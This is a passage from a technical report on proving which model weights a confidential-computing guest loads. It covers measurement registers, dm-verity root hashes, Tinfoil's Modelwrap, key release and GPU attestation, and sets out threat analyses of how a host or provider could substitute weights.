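Large models often come as several files, called shards, so the agent can apply the five steps to one shard at a time. It copies a shard, records its digest, lets the server load it and frees the memory for the next. If the third of 28 shards contains hostile code, that code can forge the entries for the remaining 25 but can't remove the third shard's entry. The verifier has to check all 28 digests and which file each belongs to, since swapping the names of two shards could change the model, as with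 the prompts in WhatsApp's directories.

The last method adapts the block hashing that Bohling and colleagues propose. On the first read, the agent hashes each 4 MiB block and keeps the digests in protected memory. A 140 GB file has 33,379 such blocks, and at 48 bytes each their digests take up 1.6 MB. The agent also hashes the whole file and extends the register with the result. On the second read, measured code compares each block with its saved digest before the loader receives it and stops if they differ, so the server never loads bytes that the host changed between reads.

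This takes twice as long as a single read but no longer than the unsafe method in its worst case. It suits a guest that is short of memory and must have the whole file's digest in the register before loading begins. Otherwise, loading shard by shard is faster and needs only modest memory.

### Recording a digest and refusing a wrong one

An agent that only records digests will let the server load model B instead of model A, as long as w_B goes into the register first. The customer therefore has to check the quote before sending a prompt, or the prompt may reach the wrong model. An agent that refuses wrong digests lets the server load a model only if w is on a list of permitted values.

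Both approaches exist elsewhere in the boot process. Measured boot records each component, while Secure Boot stops if a component's signature is invalid. Intel explains that IMA also has a measurement part, which collects hashes, and an appraisal part, which denies access to a file whose hash doesn't match a stored one.

Refusing unapproved files does not by itself prevent a double read. In Bohling and colleagues' experiment, IMA was set to refuse altered programs, but it checked the bytes from the first read and the guest ran the bytes from the second. The agent must check the copy that the server will load and refuse that copy if its digest isn't permitted. The list of permitted digests must also be measured, or the provider could add w_B to it. Tinfoil instead commits to one set of weights at launch, and the guest's kernel refuses any disk block that doesn't match.

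A refusing agent can still record what it accepts, which helps when the list permits several models.

### Adapters and models loaded after start-up

Some inference servers can load an adapter or change models without restarting. Each load needs the same five steps, and the server must have no other way to open a weight file. If an administrator's command can make the server load an adapter directly from the disk, the entries in the log will be correct, but the log will omit that adapter.

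The extra hashing adds little time for an adapter, since a 500 MB file takes half a second at the example's speed. If the agent has been running since boot, the 30-day window described earlier also applies, however carefully the agent handles the new file.

The log keeps every model that the guest has loaded. Suppose the server starts with model A, adds an adapter with digest d and later replaces both with model B. The digests in the log are then

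w_A, d, w_B

A verifier can't tell from these three values whether B replaced A or the server now offers both. The agent also needs to record the action. It could extend the register with a digest of a short text that contains the action, the model's name or slot, and the file's digest. Recording the action in the log's description field would not be enough, because no digest covers that field.

An adapter's entry should also identify the base model and any settings that control how strongly the adapter affects it. Some servers merge an adapter into the base weights, and the merged weights match neither published digest. The verifier then has to rely on the digests of the two inputs and trust the measured code to combine them correctly.

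The agent needs to add a new log entry when the server returns to an earlier model, even though the log already contains that model's digest. If the server switches from A to B and back to A, it may read A's file from the host's disk again, and the host may have changed the file. An agent that skipped files it had already measured, as IMA does, would miss the change. Its log would also end with w_B while the server was running A.

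If the server switches from model A to model B while a customer is connected, the customer might hold a quote that is genuine but no longer describes the model that answers the next prompt. To prevent this, the guest can stop new requests, finish those in progress and close its connections before it extends the register. It then loads B, creates a new connection key and includes the key's digest in the next quote. The customer's software can no longer use the old connection and has to check a quote that contains w_B before it sends another prompt.

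## Fixing the expected weights at launch and refusing all others

A provider that doesn't need to change models while the guest is running can fix the weights at launch instead. The boot chain then measures a digest of the expected weights, and the measured kernel refuses to read any that don't match, whereas the measuring agent only reports what it measures.

With a single digest of the whole file, the kernel would have to read all 140 GB before it could verify the first byte, and read it all again whenever it fetched part of the file a second time. dm-verity instead uses a tree of hashes, which lets the kernel check each small piece of the disk separately.

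### How dm-verity checks a block

To prepare the disk image, a tool splits it into blocks and hashes each one. With the usual settings, the blocks are 4,096 bytes, and the tool adds a fixed string called the salt to the front of each block before hashing it with SHA-256. Each digest is 32 bytes, so 128 fit into a 4,096-byte hash block. The tool then hashes the hash blocks in the same way, level by level, until only one block remains. The digest of that block is the root hash.

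For the 140 GB weight file in the running example, the levels have these sizes:

34,179,688 data blocks → 267,029 → 2,087 → 17 → 1

The tree has 269,134 hash blocks, which take up 1.1 GB, or about 0.8% of the file's size. The root hash is 32 bytes.

When a program reads from the disk, the kernel does the following:

1. It fetches the data block, and any hash blocks above it that are not already in memory.
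2. It hashes the data block and compares the result with the digest in the lowest hash block.
3. It hashes that hash block and compares the result with the digest one level up, and continues to the top of the tree.
4. It compares the digest of the top block with the root hash.

If every comparison succeeds, the program receives the data. Otherwise the read fails with an input/output error. The first read in the example takes five hashes, one for the data block and four for the levels above it. The other 127 data blocks under the same lowest-level hash block need only one hash each, as long as the kernel keeps the checked hash blocks in memory.

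The host supplies the hash tree along with the data, so it can alter both. Only the root hash has to come from somewhere the host can't change. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page says that only the root hash authenticates the disk, so the kernel should receive that hash through a verified boot path. Android phones have worked this way since 2013, according to Tinfoil.

Some of dm-verity's options weaken the check. With "ignore_corruption", the kernel logs a bad block but still gives it to the program. With "check_at_most_once", the kernel checks each data block only on the first read, so it misses tampering while the system is running, according to the Linux kernel documentation. A guest with either option could have the correct root hash on its command line and still load altered weights. The verifier therefore has to know both the root hash and the guest's dm-verity options.

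The kernel can also require a signature on the root hash. If the provider holds the signing key, this is weaker than fixing the root hash, because the provider could sign the root hashes of both models.

### A double read with the root hash fixed

A disk image containing model A has root hash h_A, and one containing model B has root hash h_B. The provider starts its TDX guest with h_A on the measured kernel command line.

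Suppose the host tries a double read, returning A's blocks the first time and B's the second. On the second read, the kernel hashes a block of B and compares the result with the digest stored for that position. If the host has kept A's hash tree, the two differ and the read fails. If the host has also substituted B's tree, the lower comparisons succeed, but the read fails at the top because the root hash is h_B instead of the expected h_A. Combining parts of the two trees also fails, because the kernel finds a mismatch where they join. To get a false block accepted, the host would have to find a SHA-256 collision.

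The guest with 64 GB of memory can therefore safely read all 140 GB from the host repeatedly, if the kernel hashes each block after copying it into protected memory. Memory-mapped weights are also safe to fetch again, because the kernel applies the same check to any dropped page it rereads from the disk. The host can still withhold the data, but then the server fails to load the model instead of loading the wrong one.

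If the provider starts the guest with h_B instead, the boot measurements change and a verifier who expects model A rejects the machine. Copying A's digest into a register doesn't help a dishonest program, because the verifier doesn't rely on any digest recorded after boot.

### Modelwrap from packaging to mounting

Tinfoil's open-source tool Modelwrap applies this method to model weights. It takes a model on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and the identifier of a specific revision. Modelwrap downloads the files, checks them against Hugging Face's checksums and arranges them in a standard order. It then builds a read-only file system from them, computes the hash tree and combines the two in one file.

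The packaging has to produce the same bytes each time so that a customer can reproduce the root hash. Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026), the documentation for version 0.2.1, explains that the tool runs inside a container image named by digest, with fixed versions of the software that builds the file system. The tool computes the salt from the model's name and revision. Tinfoil also numbers its packaging formats, which it calls schemas, so that anyone can still rebuild an old package after the layout changes. A customer can run Modelwrap on the same revision with the same schema and compare the root hashes.

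The root hash covers a whole file system, including file names and the model's configuration files. Renaming two files in the package would change the root hash, but would not have changed the digest that WhatsApp's guests computed for a directory.

Tinfoil originally put the root hash itself on the kernel command line, as its February 2026 post describes. In the current design, described in Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure*, the command line holds the SHA-256 digest of a configuration file, tinfoil-config.yml, and that file contains the root hash:

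boot measurements → command line → digest of configuration file → root hash → weights

The extra link lets one short digest also cover the other choices listed in the file, including the container images, the version of the guest image and the command that starts the inference server. Tinfoil commits the file to a public code repository, where an automated process calculates the expected measurements and adds them to a public log.

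The guest starts as follows:

1. The firmware starts, followed by the kernel and the initial file system. The attestation report covers all three.
2. A boot program hashes the configuration file on the disk and checks that the result matches the digest on the command line.
3. The program opens the weight package through dm-verity, using the root hash from the configuration file, and mounts it read-only. The name of the folder where it appears contains the root hash.
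4. If the guest has graphics processors, the boot process checks their attestation and stops if the check fails.
5. The containers start, and the inference server loads the model from the folder named in its start-up command.

The entry for a package in the configuration file consists of the root hash, the size of the data area and an identifier. Tinfoil's *Model weights* gives the example of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose data area is 62,578,683,904 bytes, or exactly 15,277,999 blocks.

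The guest needs that size because it ignores the package's header. The hash area of a dm-verity disk usually begins with a header that gives the block size, the salt and other settings. The host supplies the header, and no hash in the tree covers it, so it is an unmeasured input like those in WhatsApp's guests. The guest can ignore the header because version 0.2.1 of Modelwrap fixes most of the settings in its code, recomputes the salt from the model's name and revision, and takes the size from the measured configuration.

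To change the model, the operator edits the configuration file, publishes a new release and deploys it. The new guest has different measurements, so a customer who checked an old quote can't be connected to the new model, as long as the connection key stays inside the guest that the quote describes. Putting the weights in the guest's disk image would have the same effect, but Tinfoil wanted to use one image for many models.

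Most customers of Tinfoil's shared service reach a model's guest through a router, which runs in its own confidential VM and checks the guest for them. The router's code pairs each model name with a code repository, and the router accepts a guest only if the guest's measurement matches that repository's latest release. Tinfoil could therefore change the weights behind a name by publishing a new release, without changing the router's measurement. The public log would show the new release, and the router publishes the release and expected measurement for each model it serves. A customer who wants a particular set of weights has to check the model's release and expected measurement as well as the router.

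### What the checks cost

The only performance figures for Modelwrap come from Tinfoil. The company tested three models, ranging from 549 MB to 554 GB, and found that the hash tree added about 0.8% to the size of each package, in line with the calculation above. Packaging the largest, Kimi K2, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, but each revision needs to be packaged only once.

Loading the files through dm-verity also took about 80% longer than loading them without it, on a fast solid-state drive with none of the files in memory beforehand. Tinfoil says that Linux 6.19 improves such reads by roughly 35% and that it plans to use this improvement. If the figure means 35% more data per second, loading through dm-verity would take about 33% longer than loading without it, instead of 80%.

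Once the server has copied the weights to a graphics processor, it stops reading the disk, so it answers requests as fast as before. A measuring agent also has to hash the whole file before the server can use it, so part of the loading delay occurs in both designs.

### Releasing a key to an approved guest

The host can read everything on a dm-verity disk, which doesn't matter for a published model. A company with a private model needs to keep the weights from whoever runs the machine. It can encrypt them and have a key service release the key only after checking a guest's attestation report.

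NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, is for a business that runs another company's model on its own servers. The steps in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* are these:

1. The model's owner builds the guest image, encrypts the weights and writes a policy that says which guests may have the key.
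2. The business that operates the servers starts the guest.
3. A verifier sends a random number. The guest returns evidence about the processor, the graphics processors and its own software, all tied to that number.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values and the policy.
5. A key service confirms the result and the identity of the guest, and sends the key over a secure channel.
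6. The guest decrypts the weights inside protected memory, and the inference server begins to accept requests.

The encrypted weights can be stored in the guest image, on a separate disk, or on a server that the guest contacts after boot. If the operator changes the kernel or the inference server, the measurements change and the guest doesn't receive the key until the new values are approved. NVIDIA has validated the architecture with Fortanix products, including one that checks the evidence and another that stores the keys.

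### Secret weights and proven weights

Key release protects the model's owner from the people who run the machine, but it doesn't prove to a customer which model is running. Suppose the provider in the running example encrypts model A and gets its guest approved. The guest receives A's key and decrypts the file, but its start-up script then loads model B from another folder. The key service correctly records that an approved guest received A's key, and the host never sees A's weights, but the customer's prompts go to B.

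The key policy can't prevent this, because it controls who may decrypt A, not what a guest does afterward. The guest's measured code has to forbid loading anything else. In the example, the provider wrote that code, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the architecture doesn't protect against a malicious guest image from the model provider.

A guest's measurements may not distinguish between two approved models. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, updating the guest image changes the measured state, while replacing the model changes the digest of the model file, the identifier of its key or the release policy. The key service could identify the model whose key it had sent, but a customer who saw only the quote could not.

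The nine acceptance tests in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* reflect the same purpose. They check, among other things, that the key service refuses an unapproved image, altered launch settings or a graphics processor in the wrong mode. None of them checks whether an approved guest can be made to load a different model after it receives its key. An operator who wants proof of the model's identity should add that test.

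Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat confidentiality for the model and for the customer's data as independent aims, and a system may provide either or both. They cite a report from RAND, an American research organisation, which calls for an audit of the code that handles the most sensitive weights, to find ways the weights could leak. A customer who wants to know which model is answering needs an audit that looks for ways the code could accept other weights.

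A guest can use encryption and dm-verity together. In Modelwrap's encrypted format, the guest decrypts the package and dm-verity then checks the decrypted blocks. The encryption method, AES-XTS, doesn't detect changes by itself, so an altered block would decrypt to meaningless data without causing an error. dm-verity would catch it. Tinfoil derives a separate key k for each package from a master key K:

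k = HKDF-SHA256(K, root hash and identifier)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys from a secret. Because the root hash is one of its inputs, the key for A's package won't decrypt B's. But anyone with the master key K can derive the correct key for any package, so a provider that holds K could also encrypt B correctly. Successful decryption therefore doesn't prove to the customer that the model is A. The evidence for that is still the root hash in the measured configuration file.

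| Design | Where the model's identity appears | What happens if the guest tries to read other weights | Can the host read the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring agent | A run-time register and its log | The agent records them and the server loads them | Yes, unless encrypted |
| Root hash fixed at launch | The boot measurements | Reads from the protected disk fail | Yes, unless encrypted |
| Key release alone | The key service's records | It depends on the guest's code | No |
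| Root hash and key release | The boot measurements | Reads from the protected disk fail | No |

### What the customer still has to trust

dm-verity is part of the Linux kernel, so a corrupt kernel can skip the check or give the server data from somewhere else. The boot measurements show that the right kernel started, but not that it is still intact on day 30. This matters less if the server loads its weights once, soon after boot. However, the example configuration in Tinfoil's guide restarts the inference container whenever it stops. An attacker who had corrupted the kernel could crash the server and supply different weights when it loaded the model again. A guest that only decrypts its weights has the same weakness, and its kernel could also reveal the key.

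The code that mounts the disk has to pass the right root hash to the kernel, leave out the options that weaken dm-verity and stop the boot if anything fails, which WhatsApp's guests did not do at first. The host may control the disk that holds the configuration file, so the boot program also has to hash and interpret the same copy of that file. In a guest that relies on key release, the corresponding code has to decrypt the intended file with the key and must not fall back to an unencrypted file if decryption fails.

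Finally, the inference server has to read its weights from the protected disk. Tinfoil's statement that the system "cannot read bytes that don't match the committed hash" applies only to reads from that disk. The provider could mount model A's package correctly, never open it, and load a smaller model from the server's container image. dm-verity would report no error because the server would never read the disk.

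Tinfoil's configuration file contains the server's start-up command, so a customer can see which folder the command names and whether that folder's name contains the expected root hash. The same command separately sets the model name that the server gives to customers, and nothing ties that name to the weights. A provider could write "model-a" there while the folder contained model B.

A modified server could ignore the folder named in its command. The configuration file identifies the container image by digest, so the customer can establish which program ran, but somebody still has to read that program's source code to confirm that it loads the model from that folder.

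Limiting what the guest can reach makes this easier to check. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a setup in which the guest may connect only to the attestation and key services and to approved addresses for model files and applications. The server then has fewer places to get other weights from, but it could still load them from the approved addresses or the guest's own disks. Tinfoil offers optional writable encrypted disks and says that the attestation measurement doesn't cover their contents. A customer who finds such a disk in the configuration should check that the server can't load a model or an adapter from it.

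## Who can write to the measurement record

A measuring agent's evidence consists entirely of register entries made after boot, whereas a root hash fixed at launch needs none. Other programs in the guest may be able to write to the same register. If one of them records w_A, the customer sees the same digest as if the agent had hashed model A.

### An entry without an author

Extending a register combines its old value with a new digest, and neither identifies the program that supplied the digest. The hardware's key signs the quote, whichever program wrote the entry. The log can contain a note such as "recorded by the agent", but any program that can extend the register can write that note. Hashing the note together with the digest would prevent later changes to it, but wouldn't show which program wrote it.

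Suppose the provider's guest has a maintenance program that runs with administrator rights. The firmware, kernel and agent are all genuine, and the boot record covers them. The maintenance program then does the following:

1. It stops the agent before the agent has hashed anything.
2. It extends RTMR[3] by w_A, which it copied from the model publisher's web page.
3. It adds w_A to the event log with the agent's usual note.
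4. It starts the inference server with model B.

The register ends at SHA-384(R₀ ‖ w_A), the same value as on an honest machine. Nobody had to replace the agent, corrupt the kernel or give the agent the wrong file.

The log looks different if the agent also runs:

| What happens in the guest | Weight digests in the log |
|---|---|
| The agent hashes A and the server loads A | w_A |
| The maintenance program stops the agent and records w_A, and the server loads B | w_A |
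| The maintenance program records w_A, then the agent hashes B and the server loads B | w_A, w_B |
| The agent hashes B and the server loads B, then the maintenance program records w_A | w_B, w_A |

No verifier can tell the first two cases apart. In the other two, the maintenance program can't remove w_B, so a verifier that requires w_A to be the only weight digest will reject the machine. A verifier that only checks that the log contains w_A will accept the machine in all four cases.

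Rowe's *Bundling Evidence for Layered Attestation* describes a larger version of this attack. In his virus-scan example, five measurements go into one shared register. The expected results are public, so a corrupt virus checker can extend the register with all five itself. The programs that should have measured the virus checker and the kernel take no part, and the TPM signs the quote that the verifier expects. The adversary can corrupt the virus checker weeks in advance and never has to attack the better-protected programs below it. The "recent or deep" theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes measurements that never took place.

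Ozga, Sagmeister and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud*, consider an attacker who obtains an empty record and fills it with the expected values. One of their remedies is to start each record with a random number that the customer knows. The attacker's new record would then start from a different number and end at the wrong value. The random number would not stop the maintenance program, which extends the guest's existing record from whatever value it holds.

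### When an entry counts as the agent's

If only the agent could have extended the register between boot and the quote, the agent wrote every entry. In practice, other programs could have extended it too, because the kernel carries out each extend and start-up programs often use the same register. The verifier then needs to know that the boot record covers every program that could have extended the register, and that none of them except the agent will record a weight digest.

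dstack's setup program can meet this condition. It writes to RTMR3 before the containers start, but it belongs to the measured root disk, and anyone can read its source code to see what it records. The maintenance program doesn't meet the condition if it lets an administrator run arbitrary commands, even if the boot record contains its digest. The inference server is also risky to include in W, because it handles input from strangers and an attacker could take it over without changing its measured file.

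A service that extends the register on request gives write access to every program that can call it. The agent on dstack uses such a service, so if the inference server's container can also call it, the inference server belongs in W. The service could instead get the calling program's identity from the kernel and hash it together with the digest. The verifier would then rely on the service to identify the caller correctly.

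### Restricting write access

Ordinary file permissions don't stop a Linux administrator, but mandatory access control systems such as SELinux can. The kernel presents each TDX register as a file, so an SELinux policy can allow only the agent to write to the file for RTMR[3]. The maintenance program could still stop the agent, but it could no longer record w_A, and the verifier would reject a log with no weight digest.

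The policy must also prevent other programs from altering the agent's memory or starting the agent on a file of their choice. The boot record has to cover the policy, and nobody should be able to change the policy while the guest runs. In the email system that Thomas and colleagues built, a start-up script records the digests of the SELinux and IMA policies in PCR 11 before the system installs those policies.

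Access to a TPM is harder to divide, because programs send commands through a shared interface. The TPM standard defines a label, called a locality, that identifies where a command came from, and a TPM can restrict a register or a key to certain localities. But Thomas and colleagues found that Linux has no built-in way for programs to use the extended localities, numbered 32 to 255. They recommend adding one and using SELinux to control which programs may use each locality. Their own system has to identify the signing program by a secret that only that program can read, a weakness they accepted in their third maxim.

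### Giving up access and closing the record

Write access to the register is easier to control for a few minutes than for a month. The measured start-up code can run the agent before starting the inference server or anything else that handles outside input. Once the agent has recorded the weights, the start-up code blocks write access until the next boot. Changing the permissions on the register's file may not be enough, because a Linux program that already has a file open can usually keep writing to it. The agent should therefore close the file or exit.

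Ozga and colleagues' system, WAWEL, depends on a similar step. A separate cryptographic device updates and signs the record, but each guest stores its own record and sends it with every request. Before a measuring program runs the code it has just measured, it must destroy its old copy of the record. Otherwise, that code could send the device the old copy, which doesn't contain the code's digest. Alternatively, the device can keep a counter and reject out-of-date copies.

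The agent can also mark the end of trusted recording with a closing entry, a fixed digest e that it adds after the last set of weights:

R_closed = SHA-384(SHA-384(R₀ ‖ w_A) ‖ e)

The verifier then credits the agent only with entries that come before e. If an attacker takes over the server on day 30 and records another digest, the new entry appears after e, and the attacker can't move it earlier. This works even if the guest never blocks write access.

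The closing entry, e, only shortens the period during which the verifier must know who could write to the record. If the maintenance program can write during start-up, it can record w_A and then e. The record also doesn't cover anything the server loads after the agent writes e, so the server has to refuse new weights from then on. A provider that wants to add an adapter on day 30 would have to restart the guest.

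Thomas and colleagues use a similar entry to protect their signing key. The TPM unlocks the key's outer layer of encryption only while its registers hold the expected start-up values. After the start-up script obtains the key, it extends PCR 11 with the text "ok". PCR 11 can't return to its earlier value until the machine restarts, so a later program can't unlock the key in the same way.

### Separate registers and the order of measurements

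Giving each program its own register would stop the virus checker from writing other programs' results. However, Rowe shows that the verifier then can't tell from separate quotes over those registers whether the scan came before or after the check on the virus checker, so an adversary could again repair the virus checker between the two.

Rowe's solution is to put the quote from each layer into the registers of the layer above. In his example, the root of trust (the rtm) measures programs A₁ and A₂, with results v₁ and v₂. A₁ checks the virus checker (v₃), A₂ checks the kernel (v₄), and the virus checker scans the system (v₅). The quotes then contain:

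| Quote | Whose registers it covers | Entries, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Q₁ | The rtm | v₁, v₂ |
| Q₂ | A₁ | Q₁, v₃ |
| Q₂ | A₂ | Q₁, v₄ |
| Q₃ | The virus checker | Q₂, v₅ |

Each quote also contains the verifier's random number. The adversary can't forge a TPM's signature, so Q₂ could not have existed until v₃ and v₄ were in their registers. Because v₅ comes after Q₂ in the virus checker's register, the virus checker's entry must be later than the other two.

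The measurement record proves the order in which values were extended into the TPM, but not that any measurement took place. The TPM is isolated from the rest of the system and cannot observe a measurement. Rowe therefore assumes that an uncorrupted program records only the result of its latest measurement of a target. Rowe also assumes that when such a program records a quote from the layer below and then a result, it takes the measurement after recording the quote and before recording the result.

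Rowe proves that if both assumptions hold and every reported result is good, the measurements happened from the bottom up, unless the adversary carried out a "recent" or "deep" corruption, as in his earlier theorem. An adversary therefore gains little by faking the order.

The method would help with the adapter on day 30. A separate program could check the running kernel and agent, record its result and obtain a quote. The agent would record that quote's digest, hash the adapter and record the adapter's digest d. A verifier could then see that d was recorded after the check.

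On Google's TDX machines this would only partly work, because just one register is free for the user's software. The checking program and the agent would have to share it, and each could write the other's entries. Rowe notes that physical TPMs also lack the flexible access control his method needs, and suggests virtual TPMs.

### Evidence that passes through a suspect program

A program can also alter a correct result before it reaches the verifier. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* describes a program in the kernel that measures a virus checker and hands it the result. The virus checker then adds its own scan and sends both to the verifier. If the virus checker is corrupt, the kernel program detects this, but the virus checker can replace the bad result with a good one because the only copy passes through it.

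The provider could make the same mistake with a design that puts the digest in the quote's 64-byte field. Suppose the agent hashes model B and gives w_B to the inference server, which requests the quote. A dishonest server can put w_A in the field instead.

Sending a second copy of the result through another program forces the adversary to corrupt both programs, but the second may be easy to corrupt. It is better to sign the result before handing it over, using a key that the receiving program can't use. Extending a register before the handover has much the same effect, because the server can add entries after w_B but can't change w_B itself.

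A signature doesn't protect evidence from programs that can use the same key. The paper groups programs into "places", each with its own signing key, and proves that some opportunity for tampering remains at the place where a measurement happens, unless the verifier takes the measurement itself as the last step. The designer can confine tampering to the measurer's place by having that place sign the evidence before it leaves. The paper includes an algorithm that adds the necessary signatures to any protocol written in Copland.

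For the agent, this means that a signing key is useful only if the inference server and the maintenance program can't use it.

### Keeping the record on AMD SEV-SNP

SEV-SNP has no run-time registers, so if the customer doesn't trust the host, software in the guest has to keep the record. If that software stores the record in ordinary kernel memory, a corrupt kernel can add false entries, and it can also erase w_B and start again.

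Narayanan, Almási and colleagues (2023), in *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs*, put the record in a virtual TPM at privilege level 0, the highest in the guest, and run the kernel at level 1. The verifier learns to trust the virtual TPM as follows:

1. The security processor includes the virtual TPM's code in the launch measurement.
2. At each start, the virtual TPM creates a new key pair, using random numbers from processor instructions that the host can't influence.
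3. It requests a hardware report with the digest of its public key in the 64-byte field.
4. The verifier checks the launch measurement, the key's digest and the privilege level that requested the report.

The last check matters because the kernel can also request a report containing its own key, but that report would show privilege level 1. The hardware therefore provides some evidence of authorship, but it only identifies a privilege level, not a program.

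The kernel sends commands to the virtual TPM through a page of encrypted memory. The host can halt the whole guest but can't alter a command. The virtual TPM saves nothing when the guest shuts down, so the host has no old state to restore. The drawback is that the virtual TPM can't retain secrets across restarts.

This design prevents the kernel from rewriting earlier entries, but it doesn't control which programs can add new ones. Narayanan and colleagues identify the TPM command interface as the only remaining way to attack the virtual TPM, and the maintenance program could use that interface to record w_A. The guest still needs a rule about which programs can send commands. Thomas and colleagues propose using SELinux for this in their SEV-SNP sketch.

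### Full Trust Alchemist

In *Full Trust Alchemist*, Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) describe a recording system for SEV-SNP that doesn't use a virtual TPM. They argue that running a virtual TPM at a higher privilege level requires complicated changes to the guest's software and is less compatible with standard cloud services. They also object to IMA's single log for the whole guest, because it would show one customer's activity to another.

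The recording service is on a read-only root disk, which a start-up script checks against a dm-verity root hash. Measured direct boot includes the script and the hash in the launch measurement, so the measurement indirectly covers the service too.

A component called the policy enforcer then installs two guards in the kernel. Both are eBPF programs, which the kernel checks and runs at chosen points, and they use the same security hooks as SELinux. One guard allows only the enforcer to load, list or change eBPF programs, so other programs can't remove the guards. The other controls access to a folder containing the logs, policies and attestation data. Whenever a program opens a file, this guard checks whether the file is in that folder and whether the program has the enforcer's process ID. Both guards stay in place if the enforcer stops.

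A separate component, the reporter, links the record to the hardware. At start-up it creates a key pair and puts the public key in an AMD attestation report. When a verifier sends a random number, the reporter collects the relevant entries and signs them together with that number.

In the running example, the second guard would stop the maintenance program from adding w_A to the log. But the maintenance program might create its own key pair, request its own hardware report and sign a false log. Every program here runs at the same privilege level, unlike in Narayanan and colleagues' design, so the hardware report wouldn't distinguish the maintenance program from the one that is supposed to sign the log. A provider that copies the design should therefore also restrict which programs can request hardware reports.

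The guards have other weak points. Linux reuses process IDs, so if the enforcer stopped, another program might receive its ID and pass both checks. The log isn't in an extend-only register, so a corrupt kernel could disable the guards and rewrite the whole record. It could also copy the reporter's signing key from memory, and the copy would still work after a repair. Galanou and colleagues' threat model excludes rollback attacks, in which somebody restores an older state.

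### What the recording costs

Galanou and colleagues tested the system on a 16-core AMD server. Checking a 2.6 GB root disk added 2.63 seconds to start-up, while installing the guards took less than 0.2 milliseconds. Opening a protected file averaged 1.05 milliseconds with the guards and 1.13 without them. The guards can't have made this faster, so the difference is probably noise.

The researchers used IMA to record file access during software builds, and it slowed the builds much more when many ran at once. It slowed builds of OpenSSL, an encryption library, by 3.4% with eight running in parallel and by 58% with 64. For the Linux kernel, the slowdown rose from about 5% for a single build to 62% for 64. An eBPF program that recorded only the source code each build downloaded added negligible delay.

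Producing evidence about one workload took about 12 milliseconds, including the time to generate a new hardware report and hash 12 small files. A request for the initial report took 5.9 milliseconds, of which the hardware accounted for 5.3. The paper also reports response times below 3.6 milliseconds with up to 128 simultaneous requests, which is hard to reconcile with the slower time for a single request unless the server reused a stored report.

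The 12 files totaled about 92 KB, so the 12-millisecond figure is weak evidence about a 140 GB weight file. Galanou and colleagues leave machine-learning workloads and long-running tests to future work.

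## Checks on the model after it has been loaded

Even if only the agent can write to the record, it describes the weights as they were at load time. By the time the model answers a prompt, the server has usually copied them to a graphics processor (GPU), where they may stay for weeks. Somebody could change them during the copy or afterwards. Later evidence can come from the GPU, a new check on the guest's kernel, the model's answers, or receipts that the guest signs for those answers.

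### From guest memory to the GPU

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, traced how data reaches an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. NVIDIA publishes few details of the design. The researchers therefore modified its one open-source component, the driver in the guest's kernel, and inferred the rest from patents, talks and experiments. By their account, a weight file travels as follows:

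1. The driver and a small processor on the GPU agree on secret keys.
2. The guest encrypts a piece of the file in its protected memory and puts the result in a staging buffer, an area of unprotected memory that the host can also reach.
3. The GPU fetches the piece, decrypts it and stores it in a protected region, which can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory.
4. The GPU's cores read the decrypted weights from that region whenever the model runs.

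The host can see only encrypted data in the staging buffer, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of performance and cost, adds that the transfers are authenticated, so the GPU should reject any data the host has altered. The GPU also blocks direct outside access to its protected region.

These protections work against the host, but the guest's own software can still send the GPU new weights at any time. If the driver encrypts model B instead of model A, the GPU receives B intact.

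The H100 does not encrypt its own memory. According to Gu and colleagues, the threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package, so access control is the only protection. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that the newer Blackwell generation also holds weights unencrypted, whereas *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that Blackwell's B100 encrypts its memory. The disagreement matters to a model owner who fears theft, but less to a customer, because encryption wouldn't show which model the memory holds.

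The 140 GB model in the running example also needs at least two GPUs, since even a 94 GB H100 is too small. According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, NVLink, the direct link between H100s, has no protection, so secure traffic between them has to pass through the host. An attacker who could tamper with an unprotected link could alter the intermediate results sent between GPUs, which would change the model's answers even if every weight was correct.

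### What GPU attestation covers

A GPU in confidential mode can produce a signed attestation report of its own. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what its attestation software and service can conclude from one:

- the GPU's hardware model and unique identifier
- the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware
- whether the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values
- whether Secure Boot is on and the debugging features are off
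- whether the report contains the verifier's random number, and whether the signature and certificates are valid

None of the GPU's claims in the list describe the weights or anything else that a customer's software puts in GPU memory. If the provider replaces one model with another, the claims can stay the same apart from the random number. In NVIDIA's key-release procedure, the verifier checks the GPU's evidence before the guest receives the key to the weights, so this evidence can't describe them.

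The list also has no claim named for confidential mode. Gu and colleagues say the report includes the current security settings, and Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the H100 attests to its mode. But whoever controls the host can change the GPU's settings, so a verifier shouldn't infer the mode from a successful overall result. It is safer for measured code in the guest to check the mode and load a model only if the mode is correct.

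NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly, although the claims use the word "driver". In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified kernel driver. A reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it.

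The kernel driver handles the keys and helps move the data, so a provider could install a driver that sends model B to the GPU after the agent has correctly hashed model A. The guest's boot record therefore has to cover the driver. One way to do this is to keep the driver on the dm-verity disk. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* leads to the same conclusion, because it requires any component that can access the unencrypted weights to be inside the attested boundary.

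An accelerator could check the weights itself. In *Ascend-CC* (2024), a research design for Huawei's AI processors, the driver is untrusted. The model's provider uses a secret key to compute authentication codes for the weights and the programs that process them. After the driver has copied everything into the accelerator's memory, the accelerator verifies the codes. This would catch a driver that substituted B during copying, but not a dishonest provider, who holds the key and could compute valid codes for B too.

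### Checking the running kernel again

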